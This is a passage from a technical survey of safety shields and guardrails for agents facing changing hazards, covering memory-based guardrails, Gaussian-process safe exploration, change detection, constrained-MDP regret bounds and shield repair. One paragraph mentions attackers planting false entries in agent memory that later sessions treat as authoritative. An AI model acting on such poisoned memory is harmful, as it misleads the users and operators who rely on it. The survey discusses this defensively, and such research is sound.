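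Other guardrails do change their rules. *AutoSpec* (2026) starts from safety rules written by experts and refines them with feedback from running agents. *LiSA* (2026) works from occasional user reports, because failures are often too rare to justify retraining. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores safety knowledge as small executable tools, has them independently audited, and keeps refining them.

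### When the agent does not find the warning

A stored warning helps only if the agent retrieves it in time. ShieldPPO looks up the exact state and action before every move, so it cannot miss an entry. Many text memories instead search for entries that resemble the current situation, which is less reliable. When Sima and colleagues replaced exact matching with similarity search, safe completion fell from 48.7% to 24.0%. Irrelevant detail in the descriptions of the whole scene obscured the local signs of danger, and the unhelpful results distracted the robot from its task.

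The robot can also lose track of the facts that should trigger a warning. In another test, Sima and colleagues rebuilt the graph from scratch at every step, so a running tap vanished from the record once it was out of view. The robot resolved 72.3% of such lasting hazards, down from 89.4%.

An agent that decides when to consult its memory may fail to consult it. *PReMind* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) tested this with assistants that store personal facts instead of hazards. In 140 cases, an image showed a danger, such as someone who had collapsed, and the memory held a fact that affected how the assistant should respond, such as a medical condition. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol gave an adequate response that used the right person's fact in 12.9% of cases when it had to decide whether to check its memory, and in 76.4% when it received the memory entries in advance. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 were 32.4%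 and 52.9%. The two conditions also differed in the number of turns, so retrieval may not explain the whole gap.

Oh and colleagues then trained a model with 4 billion parameters to consult its memory, use the right person's facts and respond to the hazard. Its success rate rose from 12.9% to 28.6%. It did much better on the type of hazard it had trained on (46.0%) than on new types (14.3%), and it mistook safe requests for unsafe ones more often. For fatal hazards, it seems safer to check the memory automatically before every action, as a shield does, than to rely on the agent to consult it.

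Retrieval can also return the wrong entry. Oh and colleagues tested models on people who looked alike but had different needs. One older model, RePIC-7B, used a lookalike's facts in 28.8% of the relevant cases. When the right entry was missing, the trained model admitted uncertainty or asked a question only 55.8% of the time. Oh and colleagues assumed that every stored fact was true and did not test outdated or conflicting entries.

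### Stale and false entries

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined outdated memory entries in *Remembering More, Risking More*. In one example, an office assistant is asked to confirm an address in an email thread that includes a corrected postcode, but it uses the old postcode from its memory. In another, the assistant combines two employees' severance payments into a general range and then promises a third employee a specific sum.

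An assistant's violations can accumulate for reasons other than its memory. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an assistant with memory on 1,867 emails from an Enron employee's mailbox, its violations accumulated over time, but so did those of an assistant without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. The researchers therefore saved copies of the memory at different stages and tested each copy on the same set of requests. They attributed a failure to the memory only if the assistant failed with the memory, succeeded without it, and produced unsafe content that matched a stored item.

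Even by this stricter test, violations tended to rise as memory accumulated, although nobody was attacking the system. The order of the experiences mattered less than how much had accumulated. An experimenter could evaluate a hazard map the same way, by saving it at intervals and testing each copy on every safety-critical state. This would separate errors in the map from changes in the agent's route.

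An incorrect entry can mark a safe move as dangerous or a dangerous one as safe. ShieldPPO's table contains only warnings, so an incorrect entry blocks a safe move, which forces the agent to take a detour or, at worst, removes its only route to the goal. Text memories also store instructions that worked before, and following them again can be dangerous. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe a programming assistant that saves a note on how to run a routine check, then follows it in a later session and exposes passwords. On the grid, a note that the route through (2,4) works would be just as dangerous once that cell had become deadly.

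Attackers can also plant false entries. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that stored content can become "silently authoritative", meaning that later sessions treat it as established knowledge. It recommends storing as little as possible, in a form that people can review and revoke.

*SafeCommit* (2026) proposes a check just before the agent acts. The agent keeps several plausible interpretations of its evidence, rather than trusting one memory, and tests whether the action would be unsafe under any of them. At (1,4), the record of earlier crossings is consistent with (2,4) still being safe, but also with it having turned deadly since, so the agent may cross only if it has good evidence that the cell has not turned deadly. How well this works depends on which possibilities count as plausible, because any cell could have changed since the last visit, and an agent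 that treated every such change as plausible would never move.

Entries can also contradict one another. *VEPA* (2026) notes that text memories accumulate conflicting guidance and generalise too far from single cases, so a guardrail can start to fail on cases it used to handle correctly. *VEPA* stores its policy as formal rules. Before adding a rule, the system verifies that the new rule does not conflict with the others, and it preserves rules that were already correct. It achieved the best combination of precision and recall on three benchmarks, although that comparison covered only events to which its rules applied. Preserving old rules protects well against forgetting the hazard at (3,3), but if that hazard disappears, the agent needs some way to tell that the old rule is out of date and has to change.

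## Revising the map when hazards drift, appear or vanish

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* notes that fixed constraints can become unsafe or too conservative when conditions change. Gradual change is easier to handle than sudden change because an agent that measures how a place is getting worse can leave before it becomes dangerous.

### Predicting danger from nearby readings

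A solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole has to stay in the light, but the shadows move. The rover can measure the brightness where it stands, but it also needs to know which other places are bright enough, now and a little later. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) introduces a method called ST-SafeMDP for problems like this.

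The method uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts unmeasured values and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It treats the brightness of each place as unknown and assumes that these values jointly follow a normal distribution. A function called the *kernel* sets how closely any two values are related, so a reading in one place also helps predict the brightness of its neighbours.

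Suppose a brightness below 0 is unsafe, and before any reading each place has an expected brightness of 0 and a variance of 1. The rover measures a brightness of exactly 1 where it stands. For a place whose brightness has a correlation of k with this reading, the model predicts a brightness of k, with a standard deviation of √(1 − k²). A close neighbour with k = 0.9 has a predicted brightness of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44. A more distant place with k = 0.5 has a predicted brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87.

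With many noisy readings, the prediction and its variance are

$$\mu(\eta) = \mathbf{k}(\eta)^\top (K + \omega^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(\eta) = k(\eta,\eta) - \mathbf{k}(\eta)^\top (K + \omega^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(\eta).$$

Here **y** lists the readings, **k**(η) lists the covariance of each reading with the point η, K holds the covariances among the readings, ω² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the readings, and those most closely related to η usually get the most weight.

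In ST-SafeMDP, a point η is a place at a particular time, so readings become less informative as they age. If the correlation between the time of a reading and now is 0.6, multiplying it by the spatial correlation of 0.9 gives 0.54. The prediction for the close neighbour then falls to 0.54, and its standard deviation rises to 0.84.

The agent accepts a place as safe only if a cautious estimate of its value, the lower confidence bound, is above the threshold. The bound is

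$$l(\eta) = \mu(\eta) - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(\eta),$$

where a larger β makes the agent more careful. Wachi and colleagues used β = 2 in their experiments, which puts the bound 1.41 standard deviations below the prediction. In the example, the neighbour has a lower bound of 0.28 when the reading is fresh and −0.65 when it is old, so an old reading can no longer certify it.

Their kernel is a sum of three parts. The first depends only on place and represents ground that tends to be brighter than its surroundings. The second depends only on time and represents changes that affect the whole area. The third multiplies a place term by a time term to represent local changes, such as a shadow crossing one slope.

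### A safe set that can shrink

ST-SafeMDP also assumes a limit on how fast safety can decline. Such a limit is called a *Lipschitz constant*. Let L_s be the largest possible loss of safety per cell of distance and L_t the largest possible loss per time step. A reading with lower bound l then certifies a place d cells away for n more steps if

$$l - L_s d - L_t n \ge h,$$

where h is the safety threshold.

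Suppose the lower bound at the measured cell is 0.30 above the threshold and both constants are 0.1, so the margin shrinks by 0.1 for each cell of distance and each time step. The measured cell stays certified for three steps, a neighbouring cell, with a margin of 0.20, for two, and a cell two moves away for one. When a cell's certification expires, the agent needs a new reading.

To enter the safe set, a place must be safe according to these bounds, be reachable in one move from the previous safe set, and leave the agent a safe next move. When hazards don't change, the agent can instead rely on returning to ground it has already found safe. On the Moon, that ground may be dark by the time the rover gets back, so the agent checks where it could go at the next step. This check makes the agent less likely to run out of safe moves but doesn't rule it out, because it looks only one move ahead.

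Wachi and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulated runs on a 20-by-20 grid whose safety values drifted at random. They also simulated a 15-day lunar mission in an area one kilometre square, using five real images of the surface and interpolating between them. Precision and recall describe the safe set, as before.

| Method | Grid: failures in 100 runs | Grid: precision | Grid: recall | Moon: unsafe actions | Moon: precision | Moon: recall |
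|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-SafeMDP | 0 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Without the combined place-and-time term | 25 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 14 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Ignoring time | 36 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 17 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Random moves | 100 | – | – | 47 | – | – |

Ignoring time made the agent less safe and didn't let it identify more safe ground. But ST-SafeMDP was very cautious, and on the Moon it certified only about a quarter of the safe places.

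The theoretical guarantee does not cover these runs. Wachi and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where B limits how irregular the safety function can be and γ_t is the most information that t readings could provide. With δ = 0.05 and t = 100, the formula multiplies γ_t by about 130,000, while the experiments used β = 2. The zero failures are therefore an experimental result, and 100 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3%. The grid simulation also used the same constant, L_t, to generate the drift and to set the agent's limit on it. A real rover would have to estimate that limit.

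Wachi and colleagues exclude hazards that are either present or absent, such as cliffs and rocks, and hazards that emerge suddenly between one step and the next. The hazard at (2,4) belongs to both kinds. The cells around it were completely safe just before it appeared and still are, so an agent could not have predicted it from readings there.

### Choosing safe settings as conditions change

Engineers face a similar problem when they adjust a machine whose safe settings change over time. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) adapts SafeOpt, an older method that starts from settings known to be safe and gradually adds others. SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set. The new version, TVSafeOpt, subtracts a margin at every step for what may have changed, so its safe set can shrink or even become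 empty, in which case the algorithm stops.

In one test, the starting point became unsafe for a while. TVSafeOpt detected this, but SafeOpt continued to treat the point as safe. In a simulation of three gas compressors with changing demand and gradual wear, TVSafeOpt had 73.9% fewer unsafe settings in its safe set than SafeOpt, but it covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and its total loss compared with the best possible settings was 74.9% higher.

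Li and colleagues acknowledge that Lipschitz constants are hard to estimate in practice. They provide a version that works without them and accepts any setting whose lower confidence bound meets the safety limit. This version still needs a good kernel. If the kernel is set for slow change but conditions change fast, the model gives old readings too much weight and the bounds are too optimistic.

Tomashevskiy adjusts the safety constraint itself, based on current and predicted conditions, how fast the agent adapts, and the remaining safety budget. Under the strongest changes tested, this method averaged 1.55 violations, compared with 4.76 for fixed constraints and 165.10 for an agent with no constraints. Average rewards were 110, 119 and 178 respectively, so adaptive constraints reduced violations by two thirds and reward by 8% compared with fixed ones.

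All of these methods need time to react. When a change is sudden, the agent cannot adapt beforehand and can only try to notice it quickly.

### Detecting a sudden change

*Change detection* is the statistical study of how to tell from a stream of observations that something has changed. A sensitive detector reacts quickly but raises many false alarms. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) explains that trying too hard to avoid false alarms causes long delays in detection.

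The worn wheel from the running example shows how this works. Suppose that a healthy wheel slips on 1% of moves, carrying the agent two cells instead of one, and that a worn wheel slips on 20%. A standard test called CUSUM (cumulative sum) keeps a running score of the evidence for wear:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{p_{\text{worn}}(x_n)}{p_{\text{healthy}}(x_n)}\right),$$

where x_n records whether move n slipped. A slip adds ln(0.20/0.01), or 3.0, and a normal move subtracts 0.21. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long healthy period does not delay the response to later wear.

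With an alarm threshold of 2.5, a single slip triggers the alarm. A worn wheel sets it off after five moves on average, but a healthy wheel also sets it off about once every 100 moves. With a threshold of 5, it usually takes two slips close together to trigger the alarm. This reduces false alarms to about one in 2,000 moves but increases the average delay in detecting a worn wheel to about 12 moves.

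According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, no method has the shortest average delay in detecting a change for every possible change time once the false-alarm rate is fixed. Lorden therefore looked at the worst case, and *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the best possible as false alarms become rare. In *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) instead minimise the delay that a detector exceeds only with a small chosen probability. This measure is useful for hazards because an unusually long delay can cause most of the damage.

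These delays are measured in observations, so their length in time depends on the sampling rate. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a delay of 60 samples lasts two months with daily samples and one second with 60 samples per second. An agent can observe wheel slips on safe ground without harm, but the observations that reveal a change in a deadly cell are accidents.

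Suppose agents crossing (2,4) used to break down once in 1,000 crossings for unrelated reasons, and the cell now destroys one in ten. Each loss adds 4.6 to the score and each safe crossing subtracts 0.1. A threshold of 4 triggers the alarm after one loss, whereas a threshold of 5 requires a second. Requiring the second loss gives more certainty but sacrifices another agent, while a false alarm only forces agents to detour until someone checks the cell. A low threshold therefore makes sense for new hazards.

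### Recognising a changed environment

CUSUM must be given a description of what a change would look like. *Continual Reinforcement Learning via Autoencoder-Driven Task and New Environment Recognition* (Erden, Gasmi and Faltings, 2025) presents a system that recognises new environments from images without such a description. The system uses *autoencoders*, neural networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. They reconstruct familiar kinds of images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

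The system keeps one policy and one autoencoder for each environment it has learned. At the start of an episode, every autoencoder reconstructs the agent's observations. If at least one autoencoder's error is below its threshold, the agent uses the policy paired with the autoencoder that has the smallest error. Otherwise, the system treats the environment as new and trains another policy and autoencoder.

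Setting the thresholds involves the same trade-off as in CUSUM. In the gridworld tests, Erden and colleagues set each one at the 90th percentile of the errors expected for familiar scenes, so about one familiar batch in ten should exceed it. The system still learned exactly three pairs for three tasks in every run. After the third task, it averaged 0.907 of the best reward across all three, compared with 0.324 for an agent with a single network.

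In one task, the agent had to find a gap in a wall of lava. In one episode, the system identified this task correctly, but the policy it selected made a wrong move and failed. Recognising the environment does not make the agent safe if its policy for that environment is imperfect.

The lava in this test was visible. If cell (2,4) became deadly without looking any different, the autoencoders would reconstruct the scene as well as before and the agent would keep using its old policy. Erden and colleagues suggest having the autoencoders reconstruct rewards too. That could reveal the new hazard, but only after an accident. The system also chooses a policy only once per episode, so it cannot respond to a change partway through.

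Nikonova, Xue and Renz, in *Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery*, use reward to detect change. Their agent learns rules from its failures, such as not moving right when an enemy is on the right. If an episode's total reward falls below a threshold, the agent concludes that the world has changed and starts learning rules again. On the five-by-five grid, the first death at (2,4) lowers the score from 42 to −4, which is easy to notice.

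Any change detector can miss a change, a concern Li and colleagues raise about an earlier method that returns to a backup policy and restarts exploration when it detects one. TVSafeOpt avoids the problem by assuming at every step that something may have changed, but this makes its safe set smaller.

After an alarm, the agent also has to decide which records to distrust. The death at (2,4) shows that old safe crossings of that cell are no longer evidence that it is safe, and it casts some doubt on the safe labels of other cells the agent has not visited lately. It gives no reason to doubt the warning at (3,3). A cautious agent would therefore withdraw some of its safe labels and keep all its warnings. Any shield that relied on the withdrawn labels would then need repair.

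### Why vanished hazards stay on the map

An agent learns of a new hazard from the harm it causes. When a hazard disappears, the agent keeps avoiding the place, as ShieldPPO does with the moves it has blocked, and its reward stays the same. Neither the reward threshold of Nikonova and colleagues nor a CUSUM test that counts accidents would detect that the hazard is gone.

Detection methods with proven guarantees solve this by forcing the agent to explore. *DARLING* (2026) runs a separate change detector for the rewards and transitions of every state-action pair. It interrupts normal learning at regular intervals for a probing episode, and restarts learning when a detector signals a change. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) divides the total loss of such a method into the loss from forced exploration, the loss before a change is detected, and the ordinary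 loss from learning after each restart.

Forced exploration is practical when one bad probe does little harm, and *DARLING* assumes rewards between 0 and 1 in its analysis. But every probe of a cell that is still deadly destroys an agent. Probing (3,3) in one episode out of 100 would destroy 100 agents in 10,000 episodes if the hazard never went away.

The alternative is to lower the estimated probability of a hazard as time passes without new information. Suppose a hazard has a 2% chance of vanishing at each step. After n steps without new information, the probability that it is still there is 0.98^n, which is about 13% after 100 steps. If entering saves 10 points when the hazard has gone and loses 1,000 when it hasn't, the expected loss is about 133 and the expected saving about 9, so it is still better to stay out, even though the hazard has probably gone.

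Entering breaks even when the probability p that the hazard remains satisfies

$$1000\,p = 10\,(1-p),$$

so p has to fall to about 1%. At 2% per step, this takes 229 steps. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If hazards vanish with a probability of only 0.1% per step, the chance that this one remains after 100 steps is 90%, and the agent cannot learn the true rate from places it avoids.

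The calculation changes if a successful entry opens a shortcut that the agent can use many times. At step 100, entering gains points on average if the agent will use the shortcut at least 16 times, counting the first. But this assumes that 1,000 points is the full loss when an agent dies. A lone rover that dies also loses everything it would have done afterwards, so the prospect of using the shortcut for years is a reason for more caution.

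Safe labels also become less reliable over time. Suppose each harmless cell has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming deadly at each step. If the agent last crossed a cell 100 steps ago, the chance that the cell is now deadly is about 1%, the level at which entering it to save 10 points stops being worthwhile. At these rates, a safe label should expire after about 100 steps and a warning after 229. The agent renews the labels on its usual route each time it crosses those cells, but each crossing still carries a small risk.

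### Sensing from a distance and cautious rechecks

A remote sensor can check an old hazard without putting the agent at risk. Suppose a camera reports "clear" 95% of the time when a hazard has gone and 5% of the time when it is still there. At step 100, the chance that the hazard remains is 13%, and one "clear" report lowers it to 0.8%, which is below the break-even point, so the agent can enter. One step after the agent recorded the hazard, the same report would lower the chance only from 98% to 72%. Remote sensing is therefore much more useful for checking old warnings than recent ones.

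Further reports help only if their errors are independent. If the hazard looks exactly like safe floor, the camera will miss it every time, and ten reports that the floor is safe are no better evidence than one. Remote sensing does suit some hazards. For example, orbital images like those used in the lunar simulation could show where the light had returned while the rover stayed where it was.

If a hazard has to be checked on site, the operator can send a less valuable probe. If losing the probe means losing 50 points instead of 1,000, checking at step 100 has an expected loss of about 7 points and an expected saving of about 9, so it is worthwhile even if the agent uses the shortcut only once. Asking a mentor is even better if the mentor knows the hazard's current state.

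When danger rises gradually towards a hazard, the agent can recheck the hazard from its edge. ST-SafeMDP looks for *expanders*, which are places in the safe set where a good reading could certify ground outside it. For example, if the rover found the last well-lit cell brighter than expected, that reading would certify the next cell. The rover can keep advancing this way as a shadow retreats. This does not work for a cell like (2,4), because its neighbours look the same whether or not it is deadly.

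### How losses grow with the amount of change

Theorists have asked how well any agent can do when rewards, dynamics and safety constraints all change. They usually express the answer in terms of a *variation budget*, the total amount of change over the agent's lifetime. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, define the part that concerns safety as

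$$B_g = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{x,a}\left|g_{k,h}(x,a) - g_{k+1,h}(x,a)\right|.$$

K is the number of episodes, H is the number of steps in each, and g is a safety score for taking action a in state x. Rewards and transitions have similar budgets, and B is the sum of all three. If a safe move scores 1 and a move into a hazard scores 0, (2,4) becoming deadly raises the largest score difference by 1 at each of eight steps. This adds 8 to B, no matter how many episodes follow.

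The usual measure of lost reward is *dynamic regret*, which compares the agent with the best permitted policy for each episode. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, gave the first guarantees for this setting. Their algorithm restarts part of its learning periodically so that old data cannot mislead it for long. For problems small enough to store in a table, and leaving out constants and the size of the problem, both the regret and the total violation over M episodes grow no faster than about

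$$M^{2/3}\,B^{1/3}.$$

Here B also includes how much the best policy changes. The result requires the agent to know a margin by which at least one policy satisfies the constraint in every episode. If the agent instead knows how much the constraints change between restarts, it can trade regret against violations, achieving either M^{2/3} for regret and M^{5/6} for violations, or M^{3/4} for both.

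Eight times as much change therefore doubles the bound. If the total amount of change is fixed, a lifetime 1,000 times longer lowers the average violation per episode by a factor of ten. But if new hazards keep appearing at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to M, and so does the bound, which then no longer guarantees that the agent gets safer with experience. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) notes that no useful worst-case bound on dynamic regret is possible without some limit on change, and that known lower bounds on regret also apply to problems with constraints.

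Wei and colleagues go further and prove zero total constraint violation, with regret growing as K^{4/5}B^{1/3} if the agent knows B and K^{8/9}B^{1/3} if it doesn't. The zero-violation result holds only when the number of episodes is large enough. By their formula, a five-by-five grid with four actions and eight-step episodes needs more than 10^50 episodes, however easy the constraint is to satisfy. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows but doesn't assure safety in practice.

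Restarts are also a problem for hazard memory. The algorithm of Wei and colleagues erases its visit counts and value estimates every K^{0.6}/B^{2/3} episodes. If (2,4) turns deadly once during a run of a million episodes and nothing else changes, B is 8 and the agent restarts about every 1,000 episodes. Each restart erases what the agent learned about (3,3), which never changed. Keeping a separate hazard record across restarts would prevent this, but the proofs would have to account for outdated warnings.

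### Violations that cannot be made up for

Zero total violation also depends on letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Ding and Lavaei, who count violations the same way, justify this with examples such as energy systems, where a surplus can make up for an earlier shortage. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows that offsetting can hide unsafe policies. If half of an agent's K policies are unsafe and score 1, and the other half are safe and score −1, the total violation is zero, but counting only the unsafe ones gives K/2.

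In *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) count only the unsafe episodes, or *positive* violations. They prove that both these violations and the regret grow no faster than about √T + C over T episodes, where C is the sum over all episodes of how far conditions depart from a single fixed reference.

C and B can differ greatly for the same hazard. Suppose that (2,4) is deadly for 100 of 10,000 episodes, which affects the four moves into the cell. C is then 400, and the bound of about 500 is informative. If the cell instead turns deadly halfway through and stays deadly, C is 20,000, and the bound exceeds the number of episodes. B is 8 for this lasting change and 16 for the temporary hazard, which appears and then disappears. The results based on C are therefore useful for brief disturbances, and those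 based on B for lasting changes.

Mannor and others showed in 2009 that if constraints can change without limit, no algorithm can keep both regret and violations growing more slowly than the number of rounds. This result, which both Stradi papers cite, applies when the algorithm is compared with the best policy in hindsight that satisfies the constraints on average. Zhu and colleagues avoid it by comparing their agent only with policies that are safe in every episode. They prove that regret and positive violations both grow as √K, even if an adversary chooses the costs.

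Their agent has an important advantage because after each episode it learns the penalty for every action in every state, including actions it never tried. On the grid, this would mean receiving a complete and correct hazard map after every attempt.

*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this information helps in a simpler problem with actions but no states. If the agent sees the constraint values of all actions, the bounds on regret and violations both grow as √T + C, where T is the number of rounds and C now counts only changes in the constraints. If it sees only the result of the action it took, the violation bound stays the same but the regret bound rises to √T + C√T. With a million rounds and C = 100, the regret bound rises from 1,100 to 101,000, ignoring constants.

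In the second case, the agent must also start by trying actions uniformly at random for about √T rounds, or 1,000 in this example. If one of ten actions is fatal, this kills about 100 agents. A reliable remote sensor would supply the missing information and prevent most of these losses.

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) relaxes a different assumption by no longer requiring a policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare. When the constraints come from a fixed distribution, regret and positive violations grow as √T. When an adversary chooses them, violations still grow more slowly than T, but the guarantee on reward is weaker. In all of these models, the agent can keep learning after a violation.

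## Turning an updated map into blocked actions

Marking (2,4) as deadly on the hazard map protects the agent only once the shield also blocks the four moves into that cell. If the agent can always turn back, blocking those moves is enough, because every remaining cell still has at least one safe move.

Many machines cannot turn back so easily. Suppose the agent can only move up or right, and (3,3) is already deadly. Once (2,4) also becomes deadly, an agent at (2,3) has no safe move, because up leads to (2,4) and right leads to (3,3). The shield must then also block the two moves into (2,3), right from (1,3) and up from (2,2).

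### Working backwards from the hazards

There is a standard calculation for finding such cells, which Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, build on. It starts with the set S₀ of all states that the map does not mark as hazards, and repeatedly removes the states that have no safe action left:

$$S_{n+1} = \{\, s \in S_n : \text{some action in } s \text{ leads only to states in } S_n \,\}.$$

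The calculation stops when a round removes nothing. On the up-or-right grid, S₀ has 23 cells and the first round removes (2,3). The second round removes nothing, so 22 cells remain. The goal counts as safe because the attempt ends there. The shield then allows every action that is certain to keep the agent inside the final set and replaces any other action. Corsi and colleagues prove that a shield built this way intervenes only when the proposed action could take the agent out of the set.

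Adding a hazard can only shrink the final set, so the calculation can continue from the old result. Deleting one takes more work. If the hazard at (3,3) disappeared, (2,3) would have a safe exit again, but a calculation that started from the old set would never add (2,3) back. The hazard map therefore has to store hazards separately from the cells that the shield ruled out because of them.

### Why slips require a risk threshold

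Suppose the agent can again move in all four directions, but on 4% of moves it slides in a random direction (1% for each direction). Every action in a cell next to a hazard now carries some risk, so the calculation removes all of those cells. The next round removes their neighbours, and after four rounds only the goal is left. A shield that tolerates no risk would therefore block every move on the grid.

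*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a slippery five-by-three grid with a pit. A classical shield, which permits no avoidable risk, allowed only 2% of the choices made by an agent that maximized only reward.

A shield that allows every action whose risk is within a fixed limit does not limit the total risk of a sequence of actions. On the slippery grid, the route up the first column and along the top row passes through (1,4) and (2,5). In each of these cells, the agent has a 1% chance of sliding into (2,4). Both moves satisfy a limit of 1%, but the route's total risk is about 2%. In a power-management task, Heck and colleagues found that a shield of this kind with a 1% limit allowed a policy with a 48% risk of failure.

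They also prove that no shield can always rule out every policy that is too risky without interfering with some acceptable ones. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a deadly door, and the designer accepts a total risk of 50%. A policy that takes the deadly door in only one room dies half the time, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always dies. The shield's decision depends only on the agent's current room. Allowing the deadly door in both rooms permits the policy that always dies, while blocking it in either room interferes with an acceptable policy.

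Heck and colleagues enforce the limit and accept some interference. Their shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds choices that the agent proposed, provided that even the worst policy it would then permit stays within the limit. On the slippery grid, the shield allowed 20% of choices when the limit was 10%, and 94% when the limit was 20%.

The update has to wait until the episode ends. If the shield changed as soon as the agent entered a room, it would allow that room's deadly door because it had not yet allowed the one in the other room. Each decision would look safe, but the agent would always die. This problem arises when a shield is loosened. A newly discovered hazard requires a tighter shield, and that change should be immediate. The method also requires a complete model of the environment with correct probabilities, so it does not cover the discovery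 of hazards.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit that generates such a model for gridworlds with a single command. The paper also compares agents trained under different risk thresholds in an environment with a slippery cliff beside lava.

### Combining shields prepared in advance

While a new shield is being computed, the agent has to wait or act under outdated rules. Preparing a shield for every possible set of hazards would avoid the delay, but there are far too many sets. The coarsest map that Corsi and colleagues used has 400 cells, so it has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible sets of hazards.

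They instead prepare one shield per cell, as if that cell were the only hazard. When the agent discovers obstacles, the system takes the shields for the affected cells and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. It then works backwards to remove any state left without an action.

The up-or-right grid shows why the last step is necessary. At (2,3), the shield for (3,3) allows only "up" and the shield for (2,4) allows only "right". No move satisfies both, so the system removes (2,3) and blocks the moves into it. This takes less time than calculating from scratch because the prepared shields have already ruled out many moves.

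Corsi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that could detect obstacles only within a small square around itself. Because an obstacle could lie just outside this square, the system treats the square's edge as a boundary the vehicle must not touch. The vehicle switches to a new shield only if that shield has a safe action for its current position. Otherwise it keeps using the old shield, which always has one. The designer must supply a model of how the vehicle moves, with bounds on any disturbance. Corsi and colleagues prove that the vehicle never collides and never runs out of allowed actions, as long as the obstacles do not move.

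Preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how finely the system divided up the space. Across 70 random navigation problems, updates took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step on average, and computing each shield from scratch took up to five times as long. The vehicle never hit anything, but it sometimes got stuck. The updates could still be too slow for a real vehicle. The simulated one chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, so a one-second update would arrive ten actions late unless the vehicle stopped to wait.

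The proof covers only obstacles that existed before the vehicle saw them. If (2,4) turns deadly while an agent that can move only up or right is at (2,3), no shield can save it. The vehicle also sees obstacles before it reaches them, but a hazard that looks like ordinary floor would enter the calculation only after an accident or a warning.

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also do the difficult work in advance, but their shields only become looser. An expert proves that a controller is safe for a range of unknown values, and measurements then narrow the range. For example, a train that must stop before a certain point needs a distance of v²/2b, where v is its speed and b is its guaranteed braking rate. At 20 metres per second, with a guaranteed rate of 0.5 metres per second squared, it must start braking 400 metres ahead. If measurements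 raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8, it can start braking 250 metres ahead.

Their framework requires that new knowledge never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. That is reasonable for a fixed quantity when the shield starts from the worst case. But if (2,4) later turns deadly, the shield cannot respond unless it treated the cell as dangerous from the beginning.

### Repairing a broken assumption

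Sometimes the rules behind the shield are wrong, and changing the set of forbidden cells will not fix them. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) starts with an expert-written formal specification that lists assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the agent must provide.

In their main example, an agent controls a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because the pump could ignite it. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees contradict each other and the shield has no valid action.

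A monitor watches for broken assumptions. When it finds one, the system pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

1. A logic-learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened.
2. A second program checks whether the agent can still meet all its guarantees. If it can, the system builds the new shield immediately.
3. If not, the second program produces an example of how the environment could force a failure. The learning program uses the example to weaken a guarantee, and the system builds a shield from the result.

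In the mine, the repair deletes the false assumption and requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification fits the observed events and that the agent can satisfy it, provided the new assumptions hold.

Ten agents were trained under the original conditions and tested with methane and high water occurring together. The agents with the repairable shield followed the repaired rules in every test, while none of the agents with fixed shields did. The agents with the repairable shield had an average reward of −765, compared with −1,018 for a fixed controller that already had the repaired rules but did not learn.

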